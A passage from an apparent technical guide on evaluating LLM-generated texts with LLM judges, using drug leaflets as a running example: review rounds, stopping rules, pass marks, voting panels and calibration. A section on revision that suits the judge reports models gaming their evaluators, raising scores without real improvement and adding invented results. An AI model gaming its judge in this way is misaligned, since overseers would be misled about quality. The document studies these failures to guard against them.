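Some faults become obvious only when someone compares leaflets. A simple program can count how many leaflets contain each sequence of three or more words and rank the sequences by that count. The storage instruction, the reference to section 5 and the reassuring opening would be at the top of the list because they appear in all 1,000 leaflets. The count doesn't show which phrases are wrong, but a pharmacist can check a short list of repeated phrases much faster than 1,000 leaflets.

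The program can also look for facts that should vary but don't. If the approved information contains several storage temperatures and the leaflets contain only one, something has gone wrong. Counting exact phrases will miss ideas repeated in different words, so the company should also read a random sample of leaflets side by side. In a sample of 20, a pattern that occurs in 30% of leaflets has a 99% chance of appearing at least twice. The chance falls to 61% for a pattern in 10% of leaflets and 2% for a pattern in 1%.

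Complaints from separate reviews are also worth pooling, because a fault that seems minor in one leaflet may recur in hundreds. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) automates this pooling. A language model describes the most important problem in each text, then sorts the descriptions one by one, creating a new category when none fits. The final report gives the number of texts in each category.

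The researchers tested the method on 297 faulty texts from 12 datasets, using problems people had already identified. The best models, all from 2024 or early 2025, correctly identified about two thirds of these problems. Another language model decided whether their descriptions of the problems matched the human ones. In a separate check, that model and similar ones agreed with a person 85% to 90% of the time.

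If the drug company used this method unchanged, it could miss the wrong section number, because the method examines only texts that scored poorly and records only one problem in each. The leaflets with the wrong section number got a B, and in a worse leaflet the method would record a more serious fault instead. The company should therefore pool every complaint, including those about leaflets that passed.

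The most direct way to find template errors is to check the template itself. A pharmacist can read its fixed sentences and judge whether each is true for every medicine in the range. The company can also change one fact in the source data and generate the leaflet again. If the approved storage temperature is changed but the new leaflet still shows 30°C, that figure must come from somewhere other than the data. To find errors in the source data, the company has to compare it with another source, such as the regulator's records.

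These methods find different kinds of missed error:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Roughly how many errors remain of the kinds reviewers can find | Errors that no reviewer can detect |
| Seeded errors | Kinds of error that reviewers often overlook | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Deterministic checks | Every violation of a correctly written rule | Faults that no rule covers |
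| Random audit with full sources | Common errors that reviewers lacked the information to detect | Rare errors outside the sample |
| Phrase counts | Wording that recurs across the set | Repeated ideas in different words |
| Side-by-side reading | Common patterns in structure or content | Patterns in only a few texts |
| Pooled complaints | Faults that seem minor or that reviewers rarely notice | Faults that drew no complaint |
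| Template and source checks | Errors that enter every text from one place | Errors that the generator adds to single texts |

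## Whether further review rounds converge

A company that wants more assurance about a leaflet can have the same text reviewed again, or it can revise the leaflet between reviews. An unchanged text contains a fixed number of errors, so new findings should gradually run out. When the company revises the leaflet, a fix can remove an error, add one, or merely bring the wording closer to what the judge rewards.

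### Reviewing the same text again

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second review helps, using the same 30 texts and 150 seeded errors as the first fresh-session experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every text in a new session. In three further conditions, a second session then reviewed the same text, given either nothing from the first review, the first reviewer's questions, or those questions with answers from a model playing the author.

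Recall is again the share of seeded errors found, out of five per text. Precision is again the share of reports that match a seeded error, but only the first report of each error counts as a match.

| Reviews | Reports per text | Seeded errors found | Duplicates | False reports | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 1.43 | 5.23 | 0.529 | 0.297 | 0.376 |
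| Two, with questions passed on | 15.4 | 2.96 | 3.27 | 9.17 | 0.591 | 0.197 | 0.293 |
| Two, with questions and answers passed on | 15.2 | 3.03 | 3.70 | 8.47 | 0.607 | 0.204 | 0.303 |
| Two independent reviews | 18.4 | 3.10 | 5.60 | 9.70 | 0.620 | 0.168 | 0.263 |

Song concludes that one round is best, and that reviewers invent faults in later rounds because they have run out of real ones. The independent reviews do not fit this explanation, because the second reviewer had no information about the first review and so was under no more pressure to invent faults than the first reviewer. Together the two reviewers made 18.4 reports per text, almost exactly twice the 9.3 from a single review. Precision fell because Song pooled the two lists, which added few new real errors but nearly doubled the false reports.

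Counting duplicates against precision made the fall look steeper. Without duplicates, the average counts give a precision of about 34% for one review and 24% for two. Song also ran the independent condition only once, and the others three times, so the figures for the independent condition are less certain.

The second independent review found new seeded errors in only nine of the 30 texts. On average, it found 0.43 more errors per text and made 4.47 more false reports, or about ten false reports for each additional error. This lowers F1, but a company might accept it if the errors are wrong doses and a pharmacist checks the reports. The second review would be much harder to justify if the generator acted on every report automatically.

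In a pilot, passing on the conversation led some reviewers to criticise the author's answers instead of the text. Telling them to look only for errors in the text reduced the false reports slightly.

Keeping only the findings that both reviews make would lower recall but probably remove many false reports. If each independent review found about 2.67 seeded errors and together they found 3.10, they had about 2.67 + 2.67 − 3.10 = 2.24 in common. Recall would then be about 45%, compared with 62% for the pooled list. Song tried a similar rule with three separate single reviews, keeping any finding that at least two of them made. Its F1 of 0.393 was the highest in the study, so Song recommends separate parallel reviews to anyone who can run more than one.

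How well such a rule works depends on whether real errors recur more often than false ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), about 85% of the models' findings of known security problems appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of their other reports. Some of those other reports may have been real, however, because the known problems came from Snyk's own scanner, which may have missed some. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found much less repetition in code review. Five runs of one model had only 27 correct findings in common, so keeping only those would have discarded many real ones. Merging the reports instead raised recall.

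More reviews can keep finding errors for a long time. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones eight times each. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. The eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Later readings found fewer new faults, but recall still rose by about 1.65 points for every extra point of false alarms, a ratio that hardly changed from the second reading to the eighth.

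The gains from further review rounds shrink at different rates. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), AI agents using two different models searched software interfaces for planted defects. A second run raised the share found by 8 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, and a fourth run raised it by 2 to 5 points. Both models still missed more than half of the defects after four runs.

### Resubmitting until a text passes

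Repeated reviews are more dangerous when one pass is enough. Suppose a bad leaflet passes 20% of reviews and someone submits it up to five times without changing it. It gets through unless all five reviews reject it, so its chance of passing is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Out of 40 bad leaflets, about eight would pass on the first submission and 27 within five.

This calculation assumes that every bad leaflet has the same 20% chance of passing each review. A perfectly consistent judge might pass the same eight leaflets every time and fail the other 32, so resubmitting them would change nothing. If the average pass rate is 20%, the share of bad leaflets that eventually pass is between 20% and 67%, and it is higher when the judge is less consistent.

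The company can guard against this by recording every submission of the same leaflet and setting one limit on the chance of a false pass across all of them. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes this for registries that decide which add-on skills to offer to AI agents. The registry divides a fixed allowance for false passes among all the submissions in one lineage. For example, an allowance of 20% over five attempts could give each attempt a 4% chance of a false pass. Honest authors then have to supply more evidence, and the extra amount is larger when the number of attempts they need is less predictable.

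Writing a new draft after each rejection is safer, if the generator usually writes good drafts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the chance that the first accepted draft is bad:

chance that a draft is bad and passes / chance that a draft passes

Suppose 4% of drafts are bad, and the judge passes 20% of bad drafts and 98% of good ones. The share of passed drafts that are bad is then (0.04 × 0.2) / (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.98), or 0.8%, however many drafts the company needs. For a difficult medicine where 90% of drafts are bad, the same pass rates give a share of 65%.

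*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same problem in programming. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the hard tasks that remained. When false passes were penalized, extra attempts soon stopped helping and could do more harm than good. Having a person look at a leaflet that has failed several times is therefore more useful than generating another draft.

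### Revising between reviews

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a nine-round audit of 7,152 lines of instructions, in eight files, for a system of AI agents. Claude agents looked for inconsistencies in a new session each round, and targeted edits fixed the defects between rounds.

| Round | Files that an agent read together | Defects found |
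|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

The counts fell overall, but a low count did not mean the work was nearly done. Round 4 found only two defects, and later rounds found 14 more.

These counts do not show how quickly repeated reviews would find all of a fixed set of errors, because the checklist and the range of files changed during the audit. Of the 51 defects, 14 (27%) involved more than one file, so an agent that read one file at a time could not detect them. One stage of the system, for example, produced a field called "priority_score" while the next stage expected "fix_priority", and no agent reported the mismatch until round 8. Calboreanu did not test whether a single review of all eight files at the start would have found most of the defects.

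Fixes also created new defects. Removing a setting in round 5 made an entry in the change history wrong, and an agent caught the error in round 6. If each fix adds 0.2 new errors on average, clearing ten errors takes 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 fixes. If each fix adds one or more errors on average, the process is not expected to finish.

Dong describes how a Claude agent wrote the reports on the auditing research itself and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them with access to the raw records. The reports took 3 to 21 rounds to pass. The next-to-last round always produced substantive findings, and many late complaints were about repairs the agent had made to satisfy the previous review.

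Another review can still find problems in a report that has passed. After one report passed in its sixth round, GPT-6 Astra reviewed it again, unchanged, with a different prompt and made six new substantive findings, including a count of 71 where the data showed 67. Dong cautions that this was one uncontrolled case, and that another round with the old prompt might also have found something new.

Review and repair can also leave the outcome unchanged. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), AI systems completed 40 attempts to resolve 12 software issues. Four attempts passed hidden tests before the review, and the same four passed afterward. The study is too small to show that such reviews are useless, and hidden tests do not measure every kind of improvement.

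### What a clean round shows

Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends that others wait for two in a row, each covering all the files. A single review can easily miss every remaining error. If a text contains four errors and a review has an independent 30% chance of finding each one, it will find none of them 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Two independent reviews will both find nothing about 6% of the time (0.24²).

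| Errors left | Chance of finding each | One clean review | Two clean reviews in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 49% |
| 4 | 5% | 81% | 66% |

Two reviews that find no errors are good evidence that a text does not contain four errors that are moderately hard to find, but weak evidence that it does not contain only one such error, or several that are harder to find.

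The company will also usually fix errors as it finds them and keep reviewing, so there are several points at which the rule could end the reviews too early. Suppose a leaflet starts with four errors, each review has a 30% chance of finding each remaining error, and no fix adds another. Stopping at the first clean review leaves an average of about 2.1 errors, while waiting for two clean reviews in a row leaves about 1.0.

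These figures are based on the assumption that every round is a new chance to find the error. Calboreanu tested this by having models from four companies each review a short specification, seeded with five errors, three times. Grok 4.3 missed the same outdated reference in all three runs, while the other models found it every time. Two clean rounds from Grok would therefore be no evidence that this error was absent, so it is better to use different models for the final rounds. Even then, a clean round is no evidence that the text is free of errors that no reviewer has the information to find.

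### Revision that suits the judge

A rising grade can mean that the text has improved, or that the generator has learned what the judge rewards. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this divergence between grades and quality early on. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times, acting as both author and judge. People also scored the essays, seeing only one version of each.

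The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones, which supports using a fresh review for the final grade. The gap between judge and human scores was also smaller with GPT-4, and it was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts.

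*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) shows why a rise in scores needs a control. Qwen 3.6 reviewed and edited 984 scientific papers over ten rounds. As a control, it also reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

| Edits | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Any edits, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

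Scores rose for 36% of the papers after superficial editing, but 27% of scores in the control rose with no editing because the judge was inconsistent. The remaining effect was small but statistically significant. Hatzel and colleagues did not have people review the edited papers, so they could not tell whether the papers were better or only better suited to the judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found that rewriting papers tended to raise their scores from AI reviewers. Most of the more substantive changes it found were made-up additions, such as interpretations the experiments did not support.

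*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the clearest recent example, from a working system. A revised prompt that used the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects, the system's purpose, did not change. Because the new wording was in a shared prompt, it affected every later output. A company that revises its leaflet template to raise a judge's scores would run the same risk with all 1,000 leaflets.

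Some improvements from review are probably real. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised papers using an AI reviewer's comments and could run new experiments while revising. The average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain, but scores from a separate AI reviewer also rose. The improvement was much smaller without the reviewer's feedback.

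Agreement from a second AI reviewer is still limited evidence, because *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that errors that fool one judge can also fool judges from other model families. A stronger test would have people compare the first and last versions, or check both against facts not used as feedback during revision. For the leaflets, pharmacists could grade both versions without knowing which was which.

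### Stopping rules

A pipeline needs a rule for when to stop, and the common ones fail in different ways.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Stop after three rounds | Takes no account of the text |
| No new findings | Stop after two clean reviews | May never apply if the judge always complains |
| Little change in text or score | Stop when consecutive drafts are nearly identical | The text can settle with errors still in it |
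| Budget | Stop when another round would cost more than it is worth | Needs an estimate of what another round would find |

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several stopping rules on the same drafts. One model wrote answers to 60 questions using supplied passages, and another criticised them, for up to six rounds. An LLM judge scored the drafts from 0 to 1. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which gave an average score of 0.670. "Processing" is the number of tokens the models read and wrote.

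| Rule | Average rounds | Processing | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Stop when the meaning barely changes | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also stop when the score does not improve | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Choose the best round with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

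Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, which is a problem for any rule that requires a clean review. Song's reviewers made about five false reports per text, so a pipeline that waited for a review with no reports would rarely stop. The rule is more workable if it counts only serious faults that a person or program has confirmed.

Stopping when the meaning barely changed between drafts saved 38% of the processing with no detectable loss of quality. Checking the score as well took more processing than running all six rounds, because the judge had to score every draft. Keeping the first draft scored highest of the practical rules, although its lead was not statistically significant. The tests used short factual answers from a small 2024 model, so revision might help more with longer texts.

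The hindsight figure suggests that the sequence often contains a better draft, but none of the tested rules found it. Some of the 0.115 gain is probably luck, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours drafts that the judge overrated.

It is easy to have a model revise a text until it stops changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times. At temperature 0, every abstract stopped changing, after 2.6 rounds on average. They suggest stopping when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and alter its length by less than 3%. A Gemini judge preferred the tenth version of all ten abstracts it compared, but no person checked them. Stability shows only that the model has stopped making changes, and a leaflet carefully edited for style can still give the wrong storage temperature.

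Some pipelines combine stopping rules. AstroReview, a system for reviewing and revising telescope proposals, stops when two drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and their scores differ by less than one point, or after three rounds. In *AstroReview*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that the share of proposal abstracts its reviewer accepted rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision, and by less than one percentage point after a second. But the reviewer was not strict. In a separate test, it accepted about 42% of abstracts the researchers had deliberately degraded, and 53% with the system's extra checks. The scores may have levelled off because almost everything already passed.

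A fixed limit of a few revision rounds is a reasonable default, since most of the measured gains come early. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), story scores rose only slowly after the third round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model's revisions of its own answers stopped helping after the first pass, and recommends using the remaining budget for independent answers or outside checks.

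The company can stop reviewing when the next error would cost more to find than to leave in. Song's second independent review found 0.43 new errors and made 4.47 false reports per text. If a pharmacist spends one dollar's worth of time on each report, and software removes the duplicates, finding one more error costs (0.43 + 4.47) / 0.43, or about $11, plus the cost of the review itself. That is worth paying to catch a wrong dose, but not a misplaced comma. The company can update the estimate after each round.

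Whichever rule ends the process, the latest version may not be the best. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly revised its answers with no check that each revision was an improvement. The answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Keeping a revision only if a judge found it better than the previous version prevented much of this decline. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) similarly recommends testing the versions of a prompt on examples not used to revise it, and keeping the one that does best.

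## How pass marks and voting rules are set and justified

The right pass mark depends on how often each possible mark leads to a false pass or a false fail, how much harm each kind of error does, and how many of the texts are bad.

### Costs and the share of bad texts

Suppose 10% of the company's leaflets are bad. Its judge catches 80% of the bad ones but also fails 10% of the good ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
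|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaflets | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Bad leaflets | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 accepted leaflets, 20 (2.4%) are bad. More than half of the 170 rejected leaflets are good. If only 1% of all leaflets were bad, 0.2% of those the same judge accepted would be bad, and 93% of those it rejected would be good.

Raising the pass mark catches more bad leaflets but also fails more good ones. Suppose the judge scores leaflets from 1 to 10, and each good leaflet that fails costs $20 because a pharmacist has to check it. The last three columns give the total cost of errors for 1,000 leaflets, of which 100 are bad.

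| Pass mark | Bad leaflets caught | Good leaflets failed | A false pass costs $20 | A false pass costs $100 | A false pass costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 3% | $1,340 | $4,540 | $40,540 |
| 8 | 80% | 10% | $2,200 | $3,800 | $21,800 |
| 9 | 92% | 30% | $5,560 | $6,200 | $13,400 |

Each mark is the cheapest in one of the three columns. The cheapest mark also depends on the share of bad leaflets. If that share fell to 1%, a mark of 8 would be cheapest even at $1,000 per false pass, because a mark of 9 would waste so many checks on good leaflets.

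If the company has a trustworthy probability that a particular leaflet is bad, it can compare the two risks directly. It should fail the leaflet when

probability of being bad > cost of a false fail / (cost of a false fail + cost of a false pass)

With costs of $20 and $1,000, the limit is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%.

### Thresholds in developers' pipelines

Developers who describe their own pipelines explain their checks better than the numbers they set. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide from OpenAI, describes a model that summarises sections of regulatory documents for drug companies. Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1.

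| Grader | Pass mark | What the mark means |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 0.8 | The summary can leave out one name in five |
| Length | 0.85 | The summary can have 65 to 135 words, for a target of 100 |
| Similarity to the source | 0.85 | The number has no plain equivalent |
| LLM judge | 0.85 | The summary must be in the upper part of the "excellent" band |

The guide's table of graders explains why each grader is used but not why its pass mark was chosen. Three graders have the same pass mark, although their scores have little in common. The LLM judge's rubric describes all scores from 0.75 to 0.99 in the same words, so it gives no reason why 0.84 should fail and 0.86 should pass.

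In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the developer sets the pass mark. The example uses 0.5, the score for an answer only "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference.

In Anthropic's software pipeline, which also has fixed thresholds, the evaluator at first found real problems but classed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the developer checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. This brought the evaluator's verdicts closer to that one person's judgment but did not measure how many false passes the thresholds allowed.

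Pass marks like these may work well where they are used, but a company that adopts one for a different judge still has to test how it performs.

### A pass mark belongs to one judge

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers fill in the same form for 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference.

| Reviewer | Average rating out of 10 | Papers rated weak accept or higher |
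|---|---|---|
| Jev (a decision model) | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

If "weak accept" were the pass mark, four reviewers would accept nearly everything and two would reject nearly everything. By comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of papers the previous year.

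Giving each reviewer its own pass mark would correct for differences in severity, but the reviewers would still choose different papers, since the rank correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. A conference can accept the top 27.4% of each reviewer's list because it has limited space. A fixed share wouldn't suit the drug company, which would have to pass bad leaflets from a poor batch and reject good ones from a strong batch.

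Correcting for a judge's strictness works better for overall pass rates than for single texts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, judges' strictness changed the pass rates at a fixed mark of 50 points. Subtracting the average difference between each judge's scores and the human graders' scores largely restored the pass rates. Sunkavalli's similar correction for essays left most of the error in individual scores.

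A new version of the same judge may also need a new pass mark. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe a case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded one of its judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the texts had not become worse.

Even with one judge, accuracy varies with the pass mark. Zhu's judge checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. Its pass or fail verdicts were right 96% of the time with a pass mark of four items, 93% with five, 90% with six and 92% with seven. The average answer actually met 5.45 items, so verdicts were probably less accurate at the middle marks because more answers were close to them.

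### Texts near the mark and the border zone

A judge's run-to-run variation matters most for leaflets near the pass mark. The table shows how often a verdict would change if repeated scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about what Yagubyan measured.

| Distance of the leaflet's average score from the mark | Chance that one run gives the less usual verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
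|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 points | 31% | 43% |
| 0.6 points | 16% | 27% |
| 1.2 points | 2% | 4% |
| 1.8 points | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev five times on the same chemistry answers, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. In every such case, the average probability Jev gave that the answer met the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Leysen and colleagues found that when the same model rated a paper twice, the ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and whether it wrote a review first. A different rating changes the decision only if it crosses the pass mark, so the number of papers near the mark matters as much as the model's consistency.

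In the same study, the researchers simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, then changed one accepted paper at a time to say that an AI agent had run the experiments. Jev gives a probability for each of six rating levels, and the researchers first averaged these into a fine-grained score. The statement lowered this score by only 0.44 points on average, but because many accepted papers were just above the cut-off, the share that Jev rejected was 77 percentage points higher than with a repeat review alone. When the researchers used Jev's most likely level instead, the difference was 13 percentage points.

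*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a judge compared two models of similar strength, 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed in an identical rerun. The paper suggests, but does not test, that a contract with a required pass rate for individual items would depend on these unstable verdicts.

The drug company can set a *border zone*, a range of scores around the pass mark that triggers extra review. With a pass mark of 8, it could pass leaflets that score above 9.2, fail those below 6.8, and give the rest extra review. If repeated scores of the same leaflet have a standard deviation of 0.6, a leaflet whose average is just below 8 has only about a 2% chance of passing without extra review.

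Averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation from 0.6 to about 0.27, which is enough to settle many of these cases. Averaging doesn't remove the judge's biases, so a pharmacist or a different kind of check is better if a false pass would be dangerous. The company should review leaflets that score just above the pass mark as well as those just below it, because giving another chance only to those that narrowly failed would raise the rate of false passes, as resubmission does.

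A panel's border zone can be defined as the cases where the vote is close. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels that judged whether computer code was correct. The panels wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct code when the vote was close and 7.5% when it was not. They wrongly accepted 53.6% of faulty code when the vote was close, and still accepted 39.1% when it was not. Extra review of close votes would therefore miss many false passes.

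### Voting rules

A panel of judges needs a rule for combining verdicts. Under an *any-fail* rule, one judge can reject a text. A *majority-fail* rule requires more than half of the judges to reject it, and a *unanimous-fail* rule requires all of them.

Suppose the company uses three judges, each of which catches 80% of bad leaflets and fails 10% of good ones. The table compares independent errors with partly shared errors. In the shared case, all three judges pass the same 10% of bad leaflets and fail the same 5% of good ones. Errors on the remaining leaflets are independent, at rates that keep each judge's overall figures at 80% and 10%.

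| Rule | Bad caught, independent errors | Bad caught, shared errors | Good failed, independent errors | Good failed, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Any-fail | 99.2% | 89.9% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Majority-fail | 89.6% | 86.9% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimous-fail | 51.2% | 63.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When judges share errors, every voting rule gives results closer to those of a single judge. If all three judges always agreed, the rules would give identical results. In the shared case, an any-fail panel cannot catch more than 90% of the bad leaflets, however many judges join it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* similarly found that weighted voting could not make up for correlated errors.

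The best rule depends on how much harm each type of error does and on the share of bad texts. If reviewers' errors are independent and 10% of leaflets are bad, requiring a unanimous vote to fail a leaflet does less harm overall than requiring a majority only if a false fail is at least 1.6 times as harmful as a false pass. If 1% are bad, requiring unanimity does less harm even when a false pass is up to seven times as harmful as a false fail, because nearly all the leaflets at risk of rejection are good.

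The same rules apply to numerical scores. Under an any-fail rule, the lowest score must reach the pass mark. Under a unanimous-fail rule, only the highest must reach it. With three judges, requiring the median to reach it is a majority rule. *DLawBench* (2026) uses the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the result. If the scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave.

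Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested every any-fail panel they could form from six open models. The panels judged 492 database queries, and the researchers established which were correct by running them on ten databases. Larger panels accepted fewer faulty queries but also fewer correct ones. The best panels of two or three accepted nearly all the correct queries, but some still accepted more than half of the faulty ones.

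Ullah and Serwadda justify the strict rule on the grounds that a faulty query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, while a rejected one goes to a person. They do not quantify these consequences or compare the rule with majority voting.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared voting rules for 14 judges of feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

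The same study shows that a rule must also cover missing verdicts, because 9.7% of the judges' answers were unusable at first. With 14 judges, "fail if four object" and "pass if 11 approve" give the same result when everyone answers. But if ten approve, two object and two give no usable answer, the text passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

Majority voting can also overrule the only judge that detected a problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges classified the evidence on a claim as supporting, contradicting or mixed. In almost half of the cases where the panel missed mixed evidence, one judge had identified it but was outvoted. When any single judge could block a verdict, the panel identified 89% of the mixed cases, but its accuracy on clear-cut claims fell from 78% to 67%.

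### The school-software case

MagicSchool uses unanimous-fail panels because real failures in its products are rare and analysts have limited time. Its 21 evaluators each look for one kind of fault, such as unsafe advice or a false claim. Before adopting the panels, the company had a second model re-examine 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use, and it did not confirm 94% of them.

In the system Rohlfs and colleagues describe, many evaluators now run the same judge up to five times and flag a text only if it fails every run. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and softened many of the rubrics, for example by requiring that a fault be unambiguous. They tested the system on 2,482 synthetic cases and a separate set of 570 severe failures.

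| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision of flags | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73% to 100% | 100% |

Some of this improvement must have come from the new models, the rewritten rubrics or ordinary variation between runs rather than from the panels. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, and requiring several runs to agree can only remove flags that a single run would raise.

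Rohlfs and colleagues did not test every combination of changes, but their records give some indication of how much the panels contributed to the drop in flags. On three evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric reduced flags by about 40% on average. Five evaluators use no panel, and one of these, which checks reading level, still went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none. The logs suggest that the rubric changes mattered most.

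This matters to any company that wants to copy the method. If panels alone had removed 40% of the 4,002 flags and kept all 24 correct ones, precision would have risen only from 0.6% to 1%.

For severe failures, the team kept only cases on which people and several LLM judges agreed, so the set could not reveal failures that LLM judges tend to overlook. Some evaluators had as few as 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team also chose its settings and measured the improvement on the same 2,482 cases, and it used different methods to check the flags before and after.

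A unanimous-fail rule suits MagicSchool because these evaluators are used only to choose what analysts read, while other safeguards protect students in real time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. It would also be wrong for the drug company's final check, where one lenient run could let a wrong dose reach patients.

### Calibration with human labels

To choose a pass mark for its own judge, the company can have pharmacists grade a random sample of leaflets and run the judge on the same ones. It then counts the false passes and false fails at each possible mark, weights each count by how serious that kind of error is, and chooses the mark with the lowest total. It should test that mark on a second labelled sample, because the mark may have done well on the first partly by luck.

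Bad leaflets are usually a small part of the sample. If 4% of leaflets are bad, a sample of 300 contains about 12. A judge that catches nine of them has a measured detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%. Overall agreement with the pharmacists would hide the misses. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason.

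The labelled sample can also correct the overall pass rate. Let s be the share of good leaflets that the judge passes and f the share of bad leaflets that it passes. If a share θ of all leaflets is good, the judge's pass rate is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the opening example, the judge passes 83% of all the leaflets, including 90% of the good ones (s = 0.9) and 20% of the bad ones (f = 0.2). The corrected share of good leaflets is (0.83 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.9, which matches the true share and is seven percentage points higher than the raw pass rate.

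Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate quality when few texts are good and understate it when most are. The raw figures also make generators look more alike than they are. If the judge's pass rate is 70 percentage points higher for good texts than for bad ones, a real difference of ten points between two generators appears as seven.

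The number of human labels limits how precise the correction can be. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge passes 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 30% of answers overall. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample, then collecting more labels for either correct or wrong answers, whichever would narrow the interval more.

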